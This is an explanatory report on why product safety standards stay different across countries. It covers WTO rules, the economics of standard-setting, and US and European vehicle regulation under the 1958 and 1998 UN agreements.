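# Why technical safety standards fail to harmonize across jurisdictions

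## What counts as harmonizing a safety standard?

Harmonizing technical safety standards means making the product safety rules of two or more jurisdictions the same, or close enough that one design satisfies all of them. A jurisdiction is any authority that makes binding rules for its own territory, such as a country or the European Union (EU). The hazards are largely the same everywhere, since a badly insulated kettle can electrocute its owner in any country, but the rules often differ. A manufacturer that sells cars, electrical equipment or medical devices in several markets may therefore have to change its design, repeat its tests or apply for several approvals.

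Governments regulate consumer products partly because buyers cannot check their safety themselves. The OECD's *Analytical Report on Consumer Product Safety* (2009) gives the example of a chainsaw. A buyer can learn to handle it carefully but has no real way to tell whether its parts are faulty.

Differences between national rules attracted little attention while tariffs were high, but became more visible as governments cut tariffs under the trade agreements that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes how governments and firms came to see differing standards as an important trade barrier by the 1980s, and cites a late-1990s estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion in lost sales for the United States alone. In the mid-1980s, countries still wrote the vast majority of new product standards at home. By 2010, according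 to Büthe and Mattli, international committees were writing the substance of the overwhelming majority.

Jurisdictions therefore share many standards texts but still keep separate rules and approvals. They can do this because agreeing on a text doesn't require agreeing on its legal force or on how to prove that a product complies with it.

### Standards, regulations and proof of compliance

A standard is a published technical specification whose use is voluntary unless a law adopts it. A technical regulation is a product requirement that the law makes compulsory. According to the WTO (2017), an import that fails a technical regulation may not be sold, while one that fails a voluntary standard still may be. It may find few buyers, though, because large purchasers often write standards into their orders.

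The same standard can carry different legal weight in different places. Under one model the OECD describes, the law requires businesses to sell only safe products, and regulators can act before anyone is hurt. Standards define "safe" for a given product. Under another model, the law deals mainly with products that have caused injury or are likely to, and standards guide regulators and firms on when a breach may lead to action. Some countries combine the two.

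Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification a manufacturer uses to show that its product meets a rule. This step causes much of the trouble in the cases discussed later in this report.

- Self-certification leaves the decision to the maker, which declares before sale that the product complies. The authority may test the product once sale has begun and can typically order a recall. The maker answers for a false declaration as well as for any injury.
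- Type approval gives the decision to a public authority, which examines test results for a design before anyone may sell it. The maker must then build every unit to the approved design. It generally remains liable for defects, and the approval does not usually protect it from an injured customer's claim.
- Private third-party certification puts the decision in the hands of an independent company, usually before sale. The company tests the product and licenses the maker to use its mark. Sometimes the law requires the mark; sometimes retailers, insurers or building inspectors insist on it. The maker again carries the main liability. Whether an injured person can also sue the certifier for careless testing depends on national law.

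Two countries can adopt identically worded safety rules and still differ in how they establish compliance. If one issues approvals and the other relies on self-certification, only the first has approvals for the other to recognize.

### One kettle, two countries

Suppose a company makes an electric kettle and wants to sell it in countries A and B. Both countries use the same voltage and sockets, and each requires an approval before sale. The table shows how many designs, rounds of testing and approvals the company needs under five arrangements.

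| Arrangement | Designs | Tests | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Identical rules, separate testing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Identical rules, shared test reports | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Identical rules, mutual recognition of approvals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different rules, mutual recognition of the rules themselves | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Separate rules force a company to make two designs only when the requirements conflict. If A requires a kind of insulation that B does not accept, the company has to make two kettles and take each through its own tests and approval. If B's rule is merely stricter than A's, the company can build every kettle to B's rule and sell it in both places, though customers in A then get a more expensive kettle than their own law requires.

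If the rules are identical, the company needs only one design. It may still have to test that design twice, because each authority accepts results only from laboratories it knows, or because the authorities measure the same property in different ways. For example, Büthe and Mattli report that American and European regulators specified crash-test dummies with different heights, weights and sensor positions, even after both sides had helped agree on a "World Side Impact Dummy" in 2004. Manufacturers of cars and airbags therefore had to run at least two sets of tests.

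Shared test reports remove the second round of testing. A laboratory in jurisdiction A tests a kettle, and the authority in jurisdiction B reads the report and decides for itself whether to approve the kettle. Under mutual recognition of approvals, B gives up that decision too and admits any kettle A has approved. B then depends on the judgment of A's officials as well as the competence of A's laboratories.

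Mutual recognition of the rules themselves goes further, although it doesn't lower the count in the table. B agrees that a kettle built to A's rule, and approved in A, may go on sale in B. To justify this, B has to accept that the two rules are equivalent, meaning that they give about the same level of safety in different ways. The texts still differ, so this is strictly an alternative to harmonization, but the company saves just as much. B gives up some control over what its citizens buy, since kettles built to two different rules are now sold there.

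How much a company saves depends on which arrangement the countries choose. Suppose each additional design costs *d*, each additional round of testing costs *t*, and each additional approval costs *a*. Under fully separate rules, the company pays *d* + *t* + *a* to enter a second market. Identical rules save *d*, shared test reports save *t*, and recognition of approvals saves *a*. If costs are equal in each country, selling in *n* countries under separate rules costs (*n* − 1)(*d* + *t* + *a*) more than selling in one. Identical rules therefore save a lot when retooling a factory is the main expense, but fairly little when most of the money goes to testing.

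"Mutual recognition" can cover test reports, approvals or rules, so knowing that two governments have signed a "mutual recognition agreement" is not enough to tell which costs will fall.

### The international bodies and Article 2.4

Four international bodies recur in the history of product safety rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards on a wide range of subjects. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for electrical and electronic equipment. Büthe and Mattli credit the two together with about 80 percent of all international product standards. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the United Nations forum where governments negotiate common vehicle rules under agreements of 1958 and 1998. The World Trade Organization (WTO) writes no product standards, but its agreements limit how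 member governments may regulate traded goods.

National standards bodies, not regulators, hold the seats at ISO and IEC. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) notes that a private organization represents the United States there, while quasi-governmental bodies represent European countries. A country's standards body can therefore endorse an international standard that the country's regulator later declines to use.

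The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) is meant to narrow that gap. Under Article 2.4, a government that has decided to regulate a product must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its technical regulation if that standard exists or is about to. The government is exempt if the standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 5.4 sets a similar duty for conformity assessment. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a listed objective such as safety and accords with a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a challenger can rebut this with evidence.

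How closely a regulation must follow a standard depends on the meaning of "as a basis". The WTO's Appellate Body interpreted those words in a dispute between Peru and the EU over which fish sellers could label as sardines. It required a "very strong and very close relationship" between regulation and standard, and at a minimum that the two not contradict each other. Wijkström and McDaniels still see considerable leeway, since a regulation need not copy the standard word for word.

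The exception gives governments still more room to depart from international standards. In a case about American meat labels, a WTO panel considered an international standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body, that assigns an animal's origin to the place of slaughter. The United States also wanted shoppers to know where the animal was born and raised, and the panel found that the standard could not achieve this. By the same reasoning, a government that wants more safety protection than an international standard provides can argue that the standard is ineffective for that purpose. The complaining government must make the initial case that the standard would be effective.

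Wijkström and McDaniels also looked at how governments use these provisions when they raise concerns about one another's measures in the WTO's TBT Committee. Of the 364 concerns raised up to November 2012, 129 involved international standards, and about 90 percent of those included a challenge to a government's use of such standards. Most often the challenged government gave no clear reason for departing from the standard. Few exchanges showed signs of a resolution, but this probably understates how many were resolved, because the Committee had no procedure for reporting settled concerns.

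Article 2.4 also does not name the bodies whose standards count as international. The WTO's parallel agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three. In trade negotiations that began in 2001, one group of governments wanted the TBT Agreement to include a list too. They argued that competing standards bodies would produce contradictory requirements, split markets and give protectionist industries a chance to capture regulators. Another group replied that relevance depends on the particular standard, not on the organization that issued it. They said a list would endorse in advance everything the named bodies published, including standards that served only a few countries, and that no short list could cover every product.

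Standards organizations have a stake in the answer. ASTM International, an American private body with individual members from 121 WTO countries, regards its standards as international and welcomed the US trade office's rejection of a list. In *What are International Standards?* the US Commerce Department likewise points readers to principles for how a standards body should work, which the TBT Committee adopted in 2000. The body should be transparent, open and impartial, seek consensus, produce relevant standards, avoid duplicating other bodies' work and make room for developing countries.

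The principles have since gained legal weight. In a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that an international standardizing body must have recognized activities in standardization and be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The organization behind the dolphin standard did not qualify because new parties could join only by invitation. Britain and India also chose principles over a list in their trade agreement. Article 7.5 of the UK Government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade* requires each side to apply the TBT definitions and take the Committee's principles into account.

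This approach settles some cases but leaves others open to argument. When China, Japan, Korea and the EU objected that American packaging rules for lithium batteries on aircraft went beyond the international aviation standard, the United States did not deny it and said it wanted more protection against fires. It also criticized the standard itself, arguing that the International Civil Aviation Organization had ignored relevant science and had decided by vote instead of by consensus. The argument about protection is much harder to answer under Article 2.4 than the one about voting, which looks weak because the Appellate Body had already accepted in the sardines case that a standard can count without consensus.

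### Three levels of failure

Harmonization can fail at three levels, and the remedy is different at each.

Governments may have no common text to adopt, because nobody has written an international standard or because experts cannot yet agree on how to measure what it would cover. In 2000 the EU defended a labelling rule for genetically modified food on the ground that no international standard existed, which it attributed to a lack of international methods for detecting the modified DNA or protein. Diplomatic pressure is of little use in such a case until experts agree on how to measure.

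Harmonization can fail even when a common standard exists, because a government may decline to adopt it or adopt it with changes. Mexico drafted limits on lead and cadmium in glazed pottery that were stricter than those in the ISO standard, and told the EU that it needed greater health protection and that its circumstances as a developing country were different. Even a small national change can undo the benefit of a common standard for manufacturers if it affects how they must build the product, while a change that affects only the paperwork may cost them very little.

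Two jurisdictions can adopt a common text without accepting each other's tests. A manufacturer can then sell one design in both markets but must pay to prove its compliance again. Negotiating a better text cannot help, because the obstacle is one authority's reluctance to rely on another country's laboratories and officials. Authorities sometimes relent under pressure. Other governments challenged Brazil in the WTO's TBT Committee for refusing the results of toy tests that laboratories had carried out according to international guides, and Brazil later indicated that it would accept them.

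## Why would governments that all want safety keep different rules?

Economists and political scientists offer five main explanations for why governments keep different safety rules for the same product. Governments may want a common rule but disagree about whose rule to adopt. They may find it too expensive to replace what they have built around the old rule. They may be protecting local producers. Their national standards bodies may fit badly with the international ones. Or conditions and values may differ so much between countries that a common rule would do harm.

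Several of these explanations can apply to the same product, and governments rarely admit to protecting an industry. The explanations still lead to different expectations about which differences in rules will last, who will defend them and what would end them.

### Whose rule wins

Suppose countries A and B regulate the same product differently, and we score each arrangement by its total benefit to a country's firms and consumers. Separate rules are worth 3 to each country. A common rule is worth 6 to the country that wrote it and 5 to the other. Both countries would rather share a rule than keep separate ones, but each wants the shared rule to be its own. Game theorists call this a "Battle of the Sexes", after a couple who would rather go out together than apart but prefer different entertainments. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) builds partly on this game to explain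 how international standards come about.

This kind of dispute can delay a common rule but shouldn't prevent one, since even the country that gives up its rule gains 2. The result changes if that country must also pay a switching cost to convert its factories, equipment and laws. The table assumes that A's rule becomes the common one.

| Arrangement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 3 | 3 | 6 |
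| A's rule in both, free to switch | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| A's rule in both, switching costs B 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| The same, and A pays B 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

With a switching cost of 3, B refuses to switch because it would fall from 3 to 2, even though the total would rise from 6 to 8. A payment from A to B can change that. B needs at least 1 to be no worse off, and A will pay at most 3, so any amount in between leaves both better off. A compromise text that belongs to neither side would not help, because both countries would have to switch. If the text were worth 5 to each, both would end up with 2.

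B will adopt A's rule without compensation only if switching costs it 2 or less. If the cost is between 2 and 5, a common rule still benefits the two countries together, but B has to be compensated for switching. Above 5, they are better off keeping different rules.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a similar argument about radio, telecommunications and satellites in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that states disagreed over which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes at which one side can gain only if another loses, and that their interests and relative power explained the results. Governments did create common arrangements for sharing the radio spectrum, which none of them could do alone. They have less need to agree on product safety, because a country that keeps its own kettle rule can still have safe kettles.

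Governments take product rules to trade negotiations partly because one government may need to compensate another for changing its rules. Country A may have nothing to offer Country B on cars but could lower its tariff on B's beef. B's safety regulator, however, usually can't change its rules in return for a lower tariff. It has to justify them under a safety statute, and better access for beef exporters does not make a car safer. B's trade ministry can therefore strike a bargain that B's regulator has no legal ground to carry out. Biffi (2025) also observes in *Balancing Sovereignty and Cooperation* that commitments to remove regulatory barriers such as national product standards remain vague, both at the WTO and in preferential trade agreements.

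If governments keep different rules mainly because each wants the others to adopt its own, they should still agree that a single rule would be better, and a large enough concession on another issue should persuade one of them to switch. If a government is free to accept generous offers of this kind and still refuses, the difference must have another cause.

The scores are the weak part of this argument because nobody observes them directly, and an analyst can always pick a switching cost high enough to fit a refusal. Mattli and Büthe also concede that two-player games are too simple to describe real standard-setting, though they find them useful for thinking about it. They cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal's finding that adding players harms cooperation much less in coordination games than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. The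 number of countries alone is therefore a poor explanation for failure.

### The cost of leaving an old rule

Different rules often begin by accident. When fire destroyed much of Baltimore's historic centre in the early 1900s, fire companies came from as far away as New York, but their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Büthe and Mattli use the fire to show that separately developed standards can differ even when everyone understands the engineering the same way. By the time the mismatch causes problems, each city has an installed base, meaning the equipment, factories, skills and laws already built around its standard.

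An installed base adds to the total burden of switching and puts more of it on those who switch first. Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed this uneven burden in *Installed Base and Compatibility* for goods that are more valuable when more people use compatible ones. Suppose owners replace their equipment steadily over ten years. The first to buy the new type will own equipment incompatible with most other users' for years, while the last will hardly notice the change. Each owner has a reason to wait, so a change that would benefit them all may never start. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

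Farrell and Saloner also identified the opposite danger, which they call "excess momentum". A new standard strands people who still own the old equipment, and if those who switch ignore that loss, the market can move too fast. The theory therefore predicts that old standards will survive in some cases and not in others, depending on who bears the cost of the transition.

In their earlier model, published in 1985, inertia came instead from uncertainty. Firms may all prefer a new standard but stay with the old one because each is unsure whether the others would follow. The problem disappears if they have the same preferences and know it. Uncertainty is therefore a weak explanation for splits between regulators who have met regularly for decades and know one another's positions well.

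Unlike ordinary buyers, governments can also order everyone to switch standards on the same date. This removes the penalty for switching first, but not the cost of the new equipment.

If the installed base of equipment keeps rules different, the oldest and most persistent differences should involve long-lived equipment fixed in buildings. Differences should be rare for new products and should narrow as old equipment wears out. House wiring fits this pattern better than cars, which manufacturers redesign regularly. The installed base also poorly explains why two authorities that use the same text still demand separate tests, since neither would have to replace any equipment to accept the other's results.

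Inertia is a useful explanation when somebody can estimate the cost of switching, such as the cost of replacing existing sockets. Laws, habits and staff expertise are also an installed base, but if every existing practice counts, inertia can explain any split and no observation could refute it.

Cheap workarounds may also help different standards persist. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters as one of four ways to make products work together, along with decentralized adoption, negotiation in a standards body and following a leader. A traveller with a plug adapter has little reason to campaign for a common socket. But adapters don't solve a manufacturer's compliance problem, because no device can turn one country's approval into another's.

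### Protection of home producers

In 1986 Japan's Consumer Product Safety Association adopted a design standard for skis at the request of its young ski industry. Skis had to meet the standard to carry a safety seal, and no foreign manufacturer's skis did. The ostensible reason for the standard was that Japanese snow was different. The committee that developed it had excluded foreign manufacturers from its meetings. According to Büthe and Mattli, the American and European governments started a trade dispute, and Japan dropped the standard during the preliminary consultations, by which time the ski season was effectively over.

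The legal scholar Alan Sykes calls such behaviour "regulatory protectionism". Büthe (2008), in *The Globalization of Health and Safety Standards*, uses the term only for domestic regulations intended to impede trade.

A government can have this motive even when its citizens want exactly what people in neighbouring countries want. Costinot (2008) modelled two identical countries, each with one firm that sells in both markets, in *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards*. Each government considers its own consumers' welfare and its own firm's profits, but ignores the foreign firm's profits.

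In one version of the model, the two countries' firms are each better at making a different design. Consumers don't care which design they get, but they benefit if everyone around them has the same one. Each government then requires the foreign firm to make the local design, even when the conversion costs more than it is worth, because the foreign firm pays for it. Two countries with the same tastes end up with different rules. An obligation to treat foreign and domestic products alike doesn't prevent this, since the local firm already makes the required design.

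Falling tariffs can increase the temptation to use product rules against imports. In the model in *The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021), governments that can no longer tax imports burden them with product rules instead, so that more of the industry's firms locate at home and supply local buyers without shipping costs. Requiring equal treatment does not prevent this either, because a government that must permit the same designs for everyone leaves out the designs that would suit foreign firms.

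However, producers do not always lobby against harmonization. In *Harmonization versus Mutual Recognition*, Jørgensen and Schröder (2014) imagine a monopolist in country A and two competing firms in country B. The governments have agreed to open trade, either by allowing only goods that meet one firm's standard to cross the border or by recognizing all three firms' standards. Firms first bid for the policy they prefer and then, under harmonization, over whose standard is adopted.

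When the three products are identical and firms compete on quantity, a firm earns 36, in convenient units, in a market it has to itself, 16 in a market with one rival and 9 in a market with two. If its standard wins, the monopolist keeps its 36 at home and earns 9 abroad. If its standard loses, a rival enters its home market and it earns 16, so winning is worth 36 + 9 − 16 = 29. One of B's firms earns 16 in each country if its standard wins and 9 if the monopolist's does, so it will bid up to 16 + 16 − 9 = 23. The monopolist can bid more, so it wins the standard and stays a monopolist at home.

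B's firms can avoid that result by winning the earlier round, since mutual recognition would give each of them 9 in both markets. Jørgensen and Schröder find that B's firms do win that round when firms compete on quantity. When firms compete on price, the monopolist may get both harmonization and its own standard. So an industry that campaigns for a common rule may be trying to keep competitors out.

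Testing firms could have a more direct interest in separate rules. When a manufacturer saves money by avoiding a second round of tests, a laboratory or certifier loses that revenue. This motive is plausible, but Jørgensen and Schröder leave the cost of proving compliance out of their model, so it does not show how much influence testing firms have.

The ski case suggests four signs of protectionism: local firms ask for the rule, the committee excludes foreigners, the specification matches local products, and the government abandons the rule when challenged. Protectionism is a less likely explanation if the largest local producers want alignment and the rules still differ, which makes carmakers with factories on both sides of the Atlantic an awkward case for it.

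A loss of trade does not by itself show that national safety rules are protectionist. *Does Trade Weaken Product Quality Standards?* (Berti and Falvey, 2011) models minimum quality rules for products whose quality buyers cannot judge before purchase. In the model, independent national rules reduced trade compared with a common rule, even when regulators were not allowed to consider trade. Giving producers more influence increased trade, because they prefer a lower minimum than consumers do. Protectionist standards could be higher or lower than non-protectionist ones, so a strict rule is not necessarily a sign of protectionism.

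### Standards bodies that fit the international system badly

Büthe and Mattli found that American firms do worse than European firms at getting the standards they prefer, even though the United States and Europe have roughly equal markets and political resources. This suggests that governments and firms can't simply impose their preferred standards. Büthe and Mattli explain the gap by how each side organizes its standards work at home.

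Their evidence comes from a survey in 2001 and 2002 of standards managers and experts at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. It covered five industries, including medical devices, and drew 1,385 responses. Large majorities in both the United States and Europe expected standard-setting to become more international. But while 93 percent of European firms agreed that standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, only 52 percent of American firms did.

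ISO and IEC allow each country one member. A draft standard becomes more specific at each stage, and the committees don't normally reopen questions they have settled. Objections need a technical justification, and they carry more weight when a country's delegation is united. Firms therefore benefit from hearing about a project early and agreeing on a national position.

European countries usually have a single national standards organization, structured much like ISO and IEC, and two regional bodies help these countries agree. The United States has several hundred independent standards organizations, including some 300 trade associations. These organizations compete with one another, earn much of their income by selling standards, and share information about international projects only with their members.

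The survey answers fit this account. By the public enquiry stage, the last at which a firm can influence a standard's technical content, 83 percent of European firms typically knew about the forthcoming standard, compared with less than 70 percent of American firms. Initial proposals also differed from American firms' existing practice more often than from European firms'. After adjusting for exports, firm size and other factors, Büthe and Mattli estimated that a European firm was almost 7 percentage points more likely than a similar American firm to take part "often". American firms rarely asked the Commerce Department or Congress to step in, which suggests they were not making up the difference through political pressure.

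Büthe and Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), likewise attribute influence in these private bodies to timely information and a single national voice. Their theory helps explain who wins the contest in the payoff table, but it does less to explain why the loser keeps a separate law. American firms and regulators probably stay with domestic standards because international ones fit American products badly and are therefore more costly to adopt. The survey of firms was about voluntary standards and didn't test whether regulators behave this way.

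The explanation would gain support if American regulators rejected mostly international standards that American firms had heard about late, and if standards differed less often where a single, well-organized body represented American industry. It would lose support if standards differed just as often between countries with similar standards bodies. European countries with centralized systems, for example, still use different plugs. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to forums where governments negotiate for themselves, as they do over vehicle rules at WP.29.

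### Real differences between countries

Sykes disputes the assumption, shared by the four explanations so far, that different rules are a failure. According to Grossman and colleagues, he argues that differences in income, culture, taste and attitude to risk generally justify different regulations, even after counting the cost to firms that must satisfy them all. In his view, complete harmonization would be the best policy only in exceptional cases. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the WTO, gives the cost to firms more weight. He argues that trade negotiators now face rules with honest precautionary aims and should try to bring them closer together.

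Suppose two countries of equal size have ideal levels of strictness a distance Δ apart, and the harm to each is *k* times the square of the gap between its rule and its ideal. A common rule halfway between the two ideals causes each country a loss of *k*(Δ/2)², or *k*Δ²/2 for both together. Separate rules avoid that loss but make firms pay again for design (*d*), testing (*t*) and approval (*a*). A common rule is better when *d* + *t* + *a* is greater than *k*Δ²/2.

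If *k* is 1 and the duplication caused by separate rules costs 5, two countries should share a rule when their ideals are 2 apart, but not when they are 4 apart, because the shared rule would cost them 2 in the first case and 8 in the second. Countries therefore have little reason to keep separate rules when their values differ slightly, but can have very good reason to when their values differ a lot.

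Grossman and colleagues developed the point in a fuller model, in which a firm's fixed costs rise with the difference between the versions it makes for each market. If a product affects only its buyer, the efficient outcome has four versions, with firms in each of two countries making one for home and one for export. The export versions suit foreign buyers less well than local firms' versions do, because adapting them fully would cost too much. Mutual recognition of rules can produce this outcome if each government can set separate standards for home sales and exports.

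Mutual recognition is no longer enough when a product affects people other than its buyer, as a car affects everyone on the road. Governments then have to negotiate the details of their standards. Full harmonization is still not the best outcome, because the efficient standards differ between the two countries, and each country's are more lenient for imports than for local products.

The model assumes that buyers know what each version is worth to them, which is doubtful for hidden safety features such as the chainsaw parts in the OECD's example. Berti and Falvey nonetheless report that in 2005 the WTO similarly found a weak case for harmonizing standards that make up for buyers' lack of information.

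Mutual recognition allows for such differences, but it can make safety rules too lax. In Costinot's model, governments that must accept each other's products loosen their rules to help their exporters and ignore the harm those exports do abroad. Equal treatment, which holds imports to the importing country's own rules, leads to standards that are too strict. Costinot concludes that equal treatment is preferable when much of the trade is in goods that can do a lot of harm to third parties. The model assumes two identical countries, however, so it cannot be used to measure the value of letting different countries keep different rules.

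If countries' rules differ because their conditions or values differ, there should be evidence of that outside the regulations. The stricter country might have rougher roads, a different climate or more people at risk, and its rule should change when those conditions do. Differences in values are harder to verify, but a country that is unusually cautious about one household product should be fairly cautious about similar ones.

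Many differences between countries' safety rules are hard to justify by differing attitudes to risk. Two countries can demand different levels of protection and still measure them by the same method, so these attitudes don't explain why American and European regulators specified different crash-test dummies. They best explain how strict a rule is, and only weakly explain differences in test methods and paperwork, which account for much of a manufacturer's extra cost.

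### Large markets and the Brussels effect

A small country that keeps an unusual rule mostly hurts its own consumers, because foreign manufacturers may not bother to sell there. A split between two large markets affects other countries too. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that a common rule depends on agreement between the governments with the largest markets, in practice the United States and the EU. Once they agree, other governments tend to follow because their exporters need access to those markets. If the two disagree, Drezner expects each to promote its own standard and try to win followers.

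Drezner's model is about which governments have to agree. Explaining why Washington and Brussels disagree also requires switching costs or one of the other causes, and Drezner himself emphasizes the cost of adjustment at home. It would count against his model if the two reached a firm agreement and other countries ignored it, or if one rule spread worldwide while the two still disagreed.

Büthe and Mattli's survey counts against the idea that market power also decides the content of ISO and IEC standards. But they allow that state resources may well decide the outcome when governments negotiate directly. A jurisdiction with a large market can also let others write the international standard and then decline to use it, a power the survey didn't measure.

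The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how a rule can spread without any agreement between the large powers, which she calls the Brussels effect. A manufacturer that needs the EU market must meet EU rules there. If making a second version for other countries costs more than it saves, the company builds everything to the EU rule. Bradford argues this requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, buyers who cannot easily move out of the regulator's reach, and a product that is costly to make in several versions.

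A company makes a single version for both countries when that costs less than maintaining a separate design. Suppose the stricter rule adds $3 to the cost of a kettle, and a separate design for the laxer country would cost $5 million a year. A company that sells one million kettles a year in the laxer country would spend an extra $3 million making them to the stricter rule, so it makes a single version. A company that sells ten million there would spend an extra $30 million, so it makes two.

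This reasoning also applies outside the EU. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, distinguish negotiation in a committee from "market leadership", in which one party makes an irrevocable choice and the others follow. Büthe and Mattli point out that large developing countries such as India and Brazil increasingly write international standards into their regulations, so American firms effectively have to follow those standards to sell there.

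The Brussels effect is strongest when one rule is simply stricter than another, because no single kettle can meet two conflicting rules, however large the market. The effect also changes products before laws, so a company may still have to pay for separate tests and approvals.

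## Why do the United States and Europe test cars by different rules?

The United States and Europe wrote their car safety rules separately and check compliance differently. Europe uses type approval, which means an authority must approve a model before it goes on sale. The United States uses self-certification, which means manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, may test them once they are on sale. Officials from both sides have met for decades at WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, but many of the rules still differ. NHTSA has to publish its reasons when it makes or amends a rule, so its notices provide fairly direct evidence for judging the rival explanations.

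### Two agreements, forty years apart

The United Nations set up its Economic Commission for Europe in 1947 to help rebuild the continent and strengthen its economic ties. In 1958 European governments concluded an agreement under the Commission on common rules for vehicles and their parts, now called UN Regulations. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024) explains that each member chooses which regulations to apply, but must apply those as written and accept vehicle types that other members have approved. A manufacturer therefore needs only one approval to sell in many markets.

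The American rules, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), have a different origin. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required NHTSA's predecessor to issue its first standards by the end of January 1967 and to base them on existing ones. In practice, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022), these were the standards that the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, applied to government vehicles. New and revised standards had to follow within another year. These deadlines left little time to negotiate a common text with anyone.

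The United States did not join the 1958 Agreement. NHTSA's *Agency Policy Goals and Public Participation* (2000) gives two reasons: the United States could not feasibly develop its safety rules in what was then mainly a European forum, and NHTSA's enforcement procedures were incompatible with the requirement to recognize other members' approvals.

To illustrate the second reason, suppose a German authority approved a car that then failed NHTSA's test. NHTSA would have to either tolerate a car it believed broke the rules or refuse an approval that the agreement required it to accept.

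Carmakers have argued, with some merit, that a self-certifying country could still join the UN agreement. Members choose which regulations to apply, so a new member could start with a few. It could let its own manufacturers certify themselves to the UN text and admit foreign cars based on their approvals. But it would lose some of its power over those foreign cars. This loss of control was probably the real obstacle, though self-certification makes it more visible.

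Members amended the 1958 Agreement in late 1995 to make it easier to join. The United States wanted further changes but, in talks with the members, settled on a new, parallel agreement instead. The United States signed first, in June 1998. The new agreement took effect in August 2000, a month after it had eight parties: Canada, the European Community, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

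| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | UN Regulations | Global technical regulations (GTRs) |
| Duty to adopt them | None, but a member must apply those it chooses as written | None, but a party that votes for a GTR must start its own rule-making process |
| Stricter national versions | No | Yes |
| Recognition of other members' approvals | Yes | No |
| United States | Not a member | First to sign |

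The 1998 Agreement gave the United States a vote on global vehicle rules and let it keep its enforcement system, because it left out mutual recognition of approvals, the feature that saves manufacturers the most money. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected some global technical regulations (GTRs) to lead to identical national rules and others to rules that differed but did not conflict. It argued that countries' safety needs vary with their traffic, mix of vehicles, drivers and seat belt use. NHTSA has since based some American rules on GTRs, including its 2007 rule on door locks and its 2012 rule on motorcycle brakes.

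### Fears of rules settled abroad

In January 1999 NHTSA published a draft policy on how it would consult the public about global technical regulations. Associations of carmakers, motorcycle makers and tyre makers supported it. The American Insurance Association did not, nor did consumer and safety groups including Public Citizen, Consumers Union and the Center for Auto Safety. They feared that governments would settle rules in Geneva with little involvement from the American public, making NHTSA's later proceedings at home a formality.

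The groups wanted a binding regulation because a new administration could ignore or revoke a policy. They asked NHTSA to take comments and answer them in writing at each stage, much as it does for a domestic rule. They also wanted the United States to vote for a GTR only if it was at least as safe as the existing American standard and reflected the best available technology. Several thought harmonization should focus on test procedures and devices and not extend to performance requirements.

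Public Citizen and the insurers had reason to doubt that consumers would be heard at WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations. Outside organizations need consultative status from a United Nations body to take part, and the groups counted only two such organizations that did not represent manufacturers. They were also concerned that, under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, a foreign government might treat a global technical regulation (GTR) as the relevant international standard and use it to challenge a stricter American rule. Public Citizen worried that evidence an American court would accept might not satisfy a WTO panel.

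NHTSA kept the policy non-binding, saying it needed room to experiment under a new agreement, but printed it in the Code of Federal Regulations to give it more weight. It rejected full notice-and-comment procedures as unworkable for international negotiations, but offered two chances to comment in writing on each GTR under development and public meetings before each of the three yearly sessions of WP.29. It also rewrote its goals to put safety explicitly first and to include raising American standards at least to the level of the best foreign practice.

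Its main answer was that no global technical regulation could become American law without an ordinary rulemaking under the Safety Act. That requirement protects the public against a rule imposed from abroad. It does less to address the fear that officials who had negotiated a regulation would feel committed to it at home, although NHTSA's later conduct gives that fear little support.

### What self-certification requires of a test

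The Safety Act requires every standard to be workable, to serve a safety need and to be "stated in objective terms". In a 1972 case that Chrysler brought against the Department of Transportation, a federal appeals court explained that an objective test gives a clear answer based on instrument readings, and gives the same answer when repeated under identical conditions.

Repeatable test results matter more under self-certification because NHTSA may test a model months or years after the maker has certified it. If competent testers can disagree about the result, the maker can't know whether its certification is true, and a wrong one may mean recalling every car of that model it has sold. Under type approval, the maker learns the result before sale and can start production once the authority has approved the design, even if the examiner's judgement is debatable.

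The difference also affects how officials draft a rule. A type-approval authority has to decide how many spots on a car to test before it can issue an approval. NHTSA considers such a number unnecessary in its proposed pedestrian standard, because the maker is responsible for every point in the test area and NHTSA can choose to strike any of them. But the boundaries of that area have to be exact, so NHTSA rewrote parts of the international text that it found too loose.

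The requirement that rules be objective does not determine how strict they should be, since a lenient limit can be as objective as a severe one. The requirement can therefore account for differences in test methods but not, by itself, for differences in the level of protection. The American and European rules for adaptive headlights differ in both respects.

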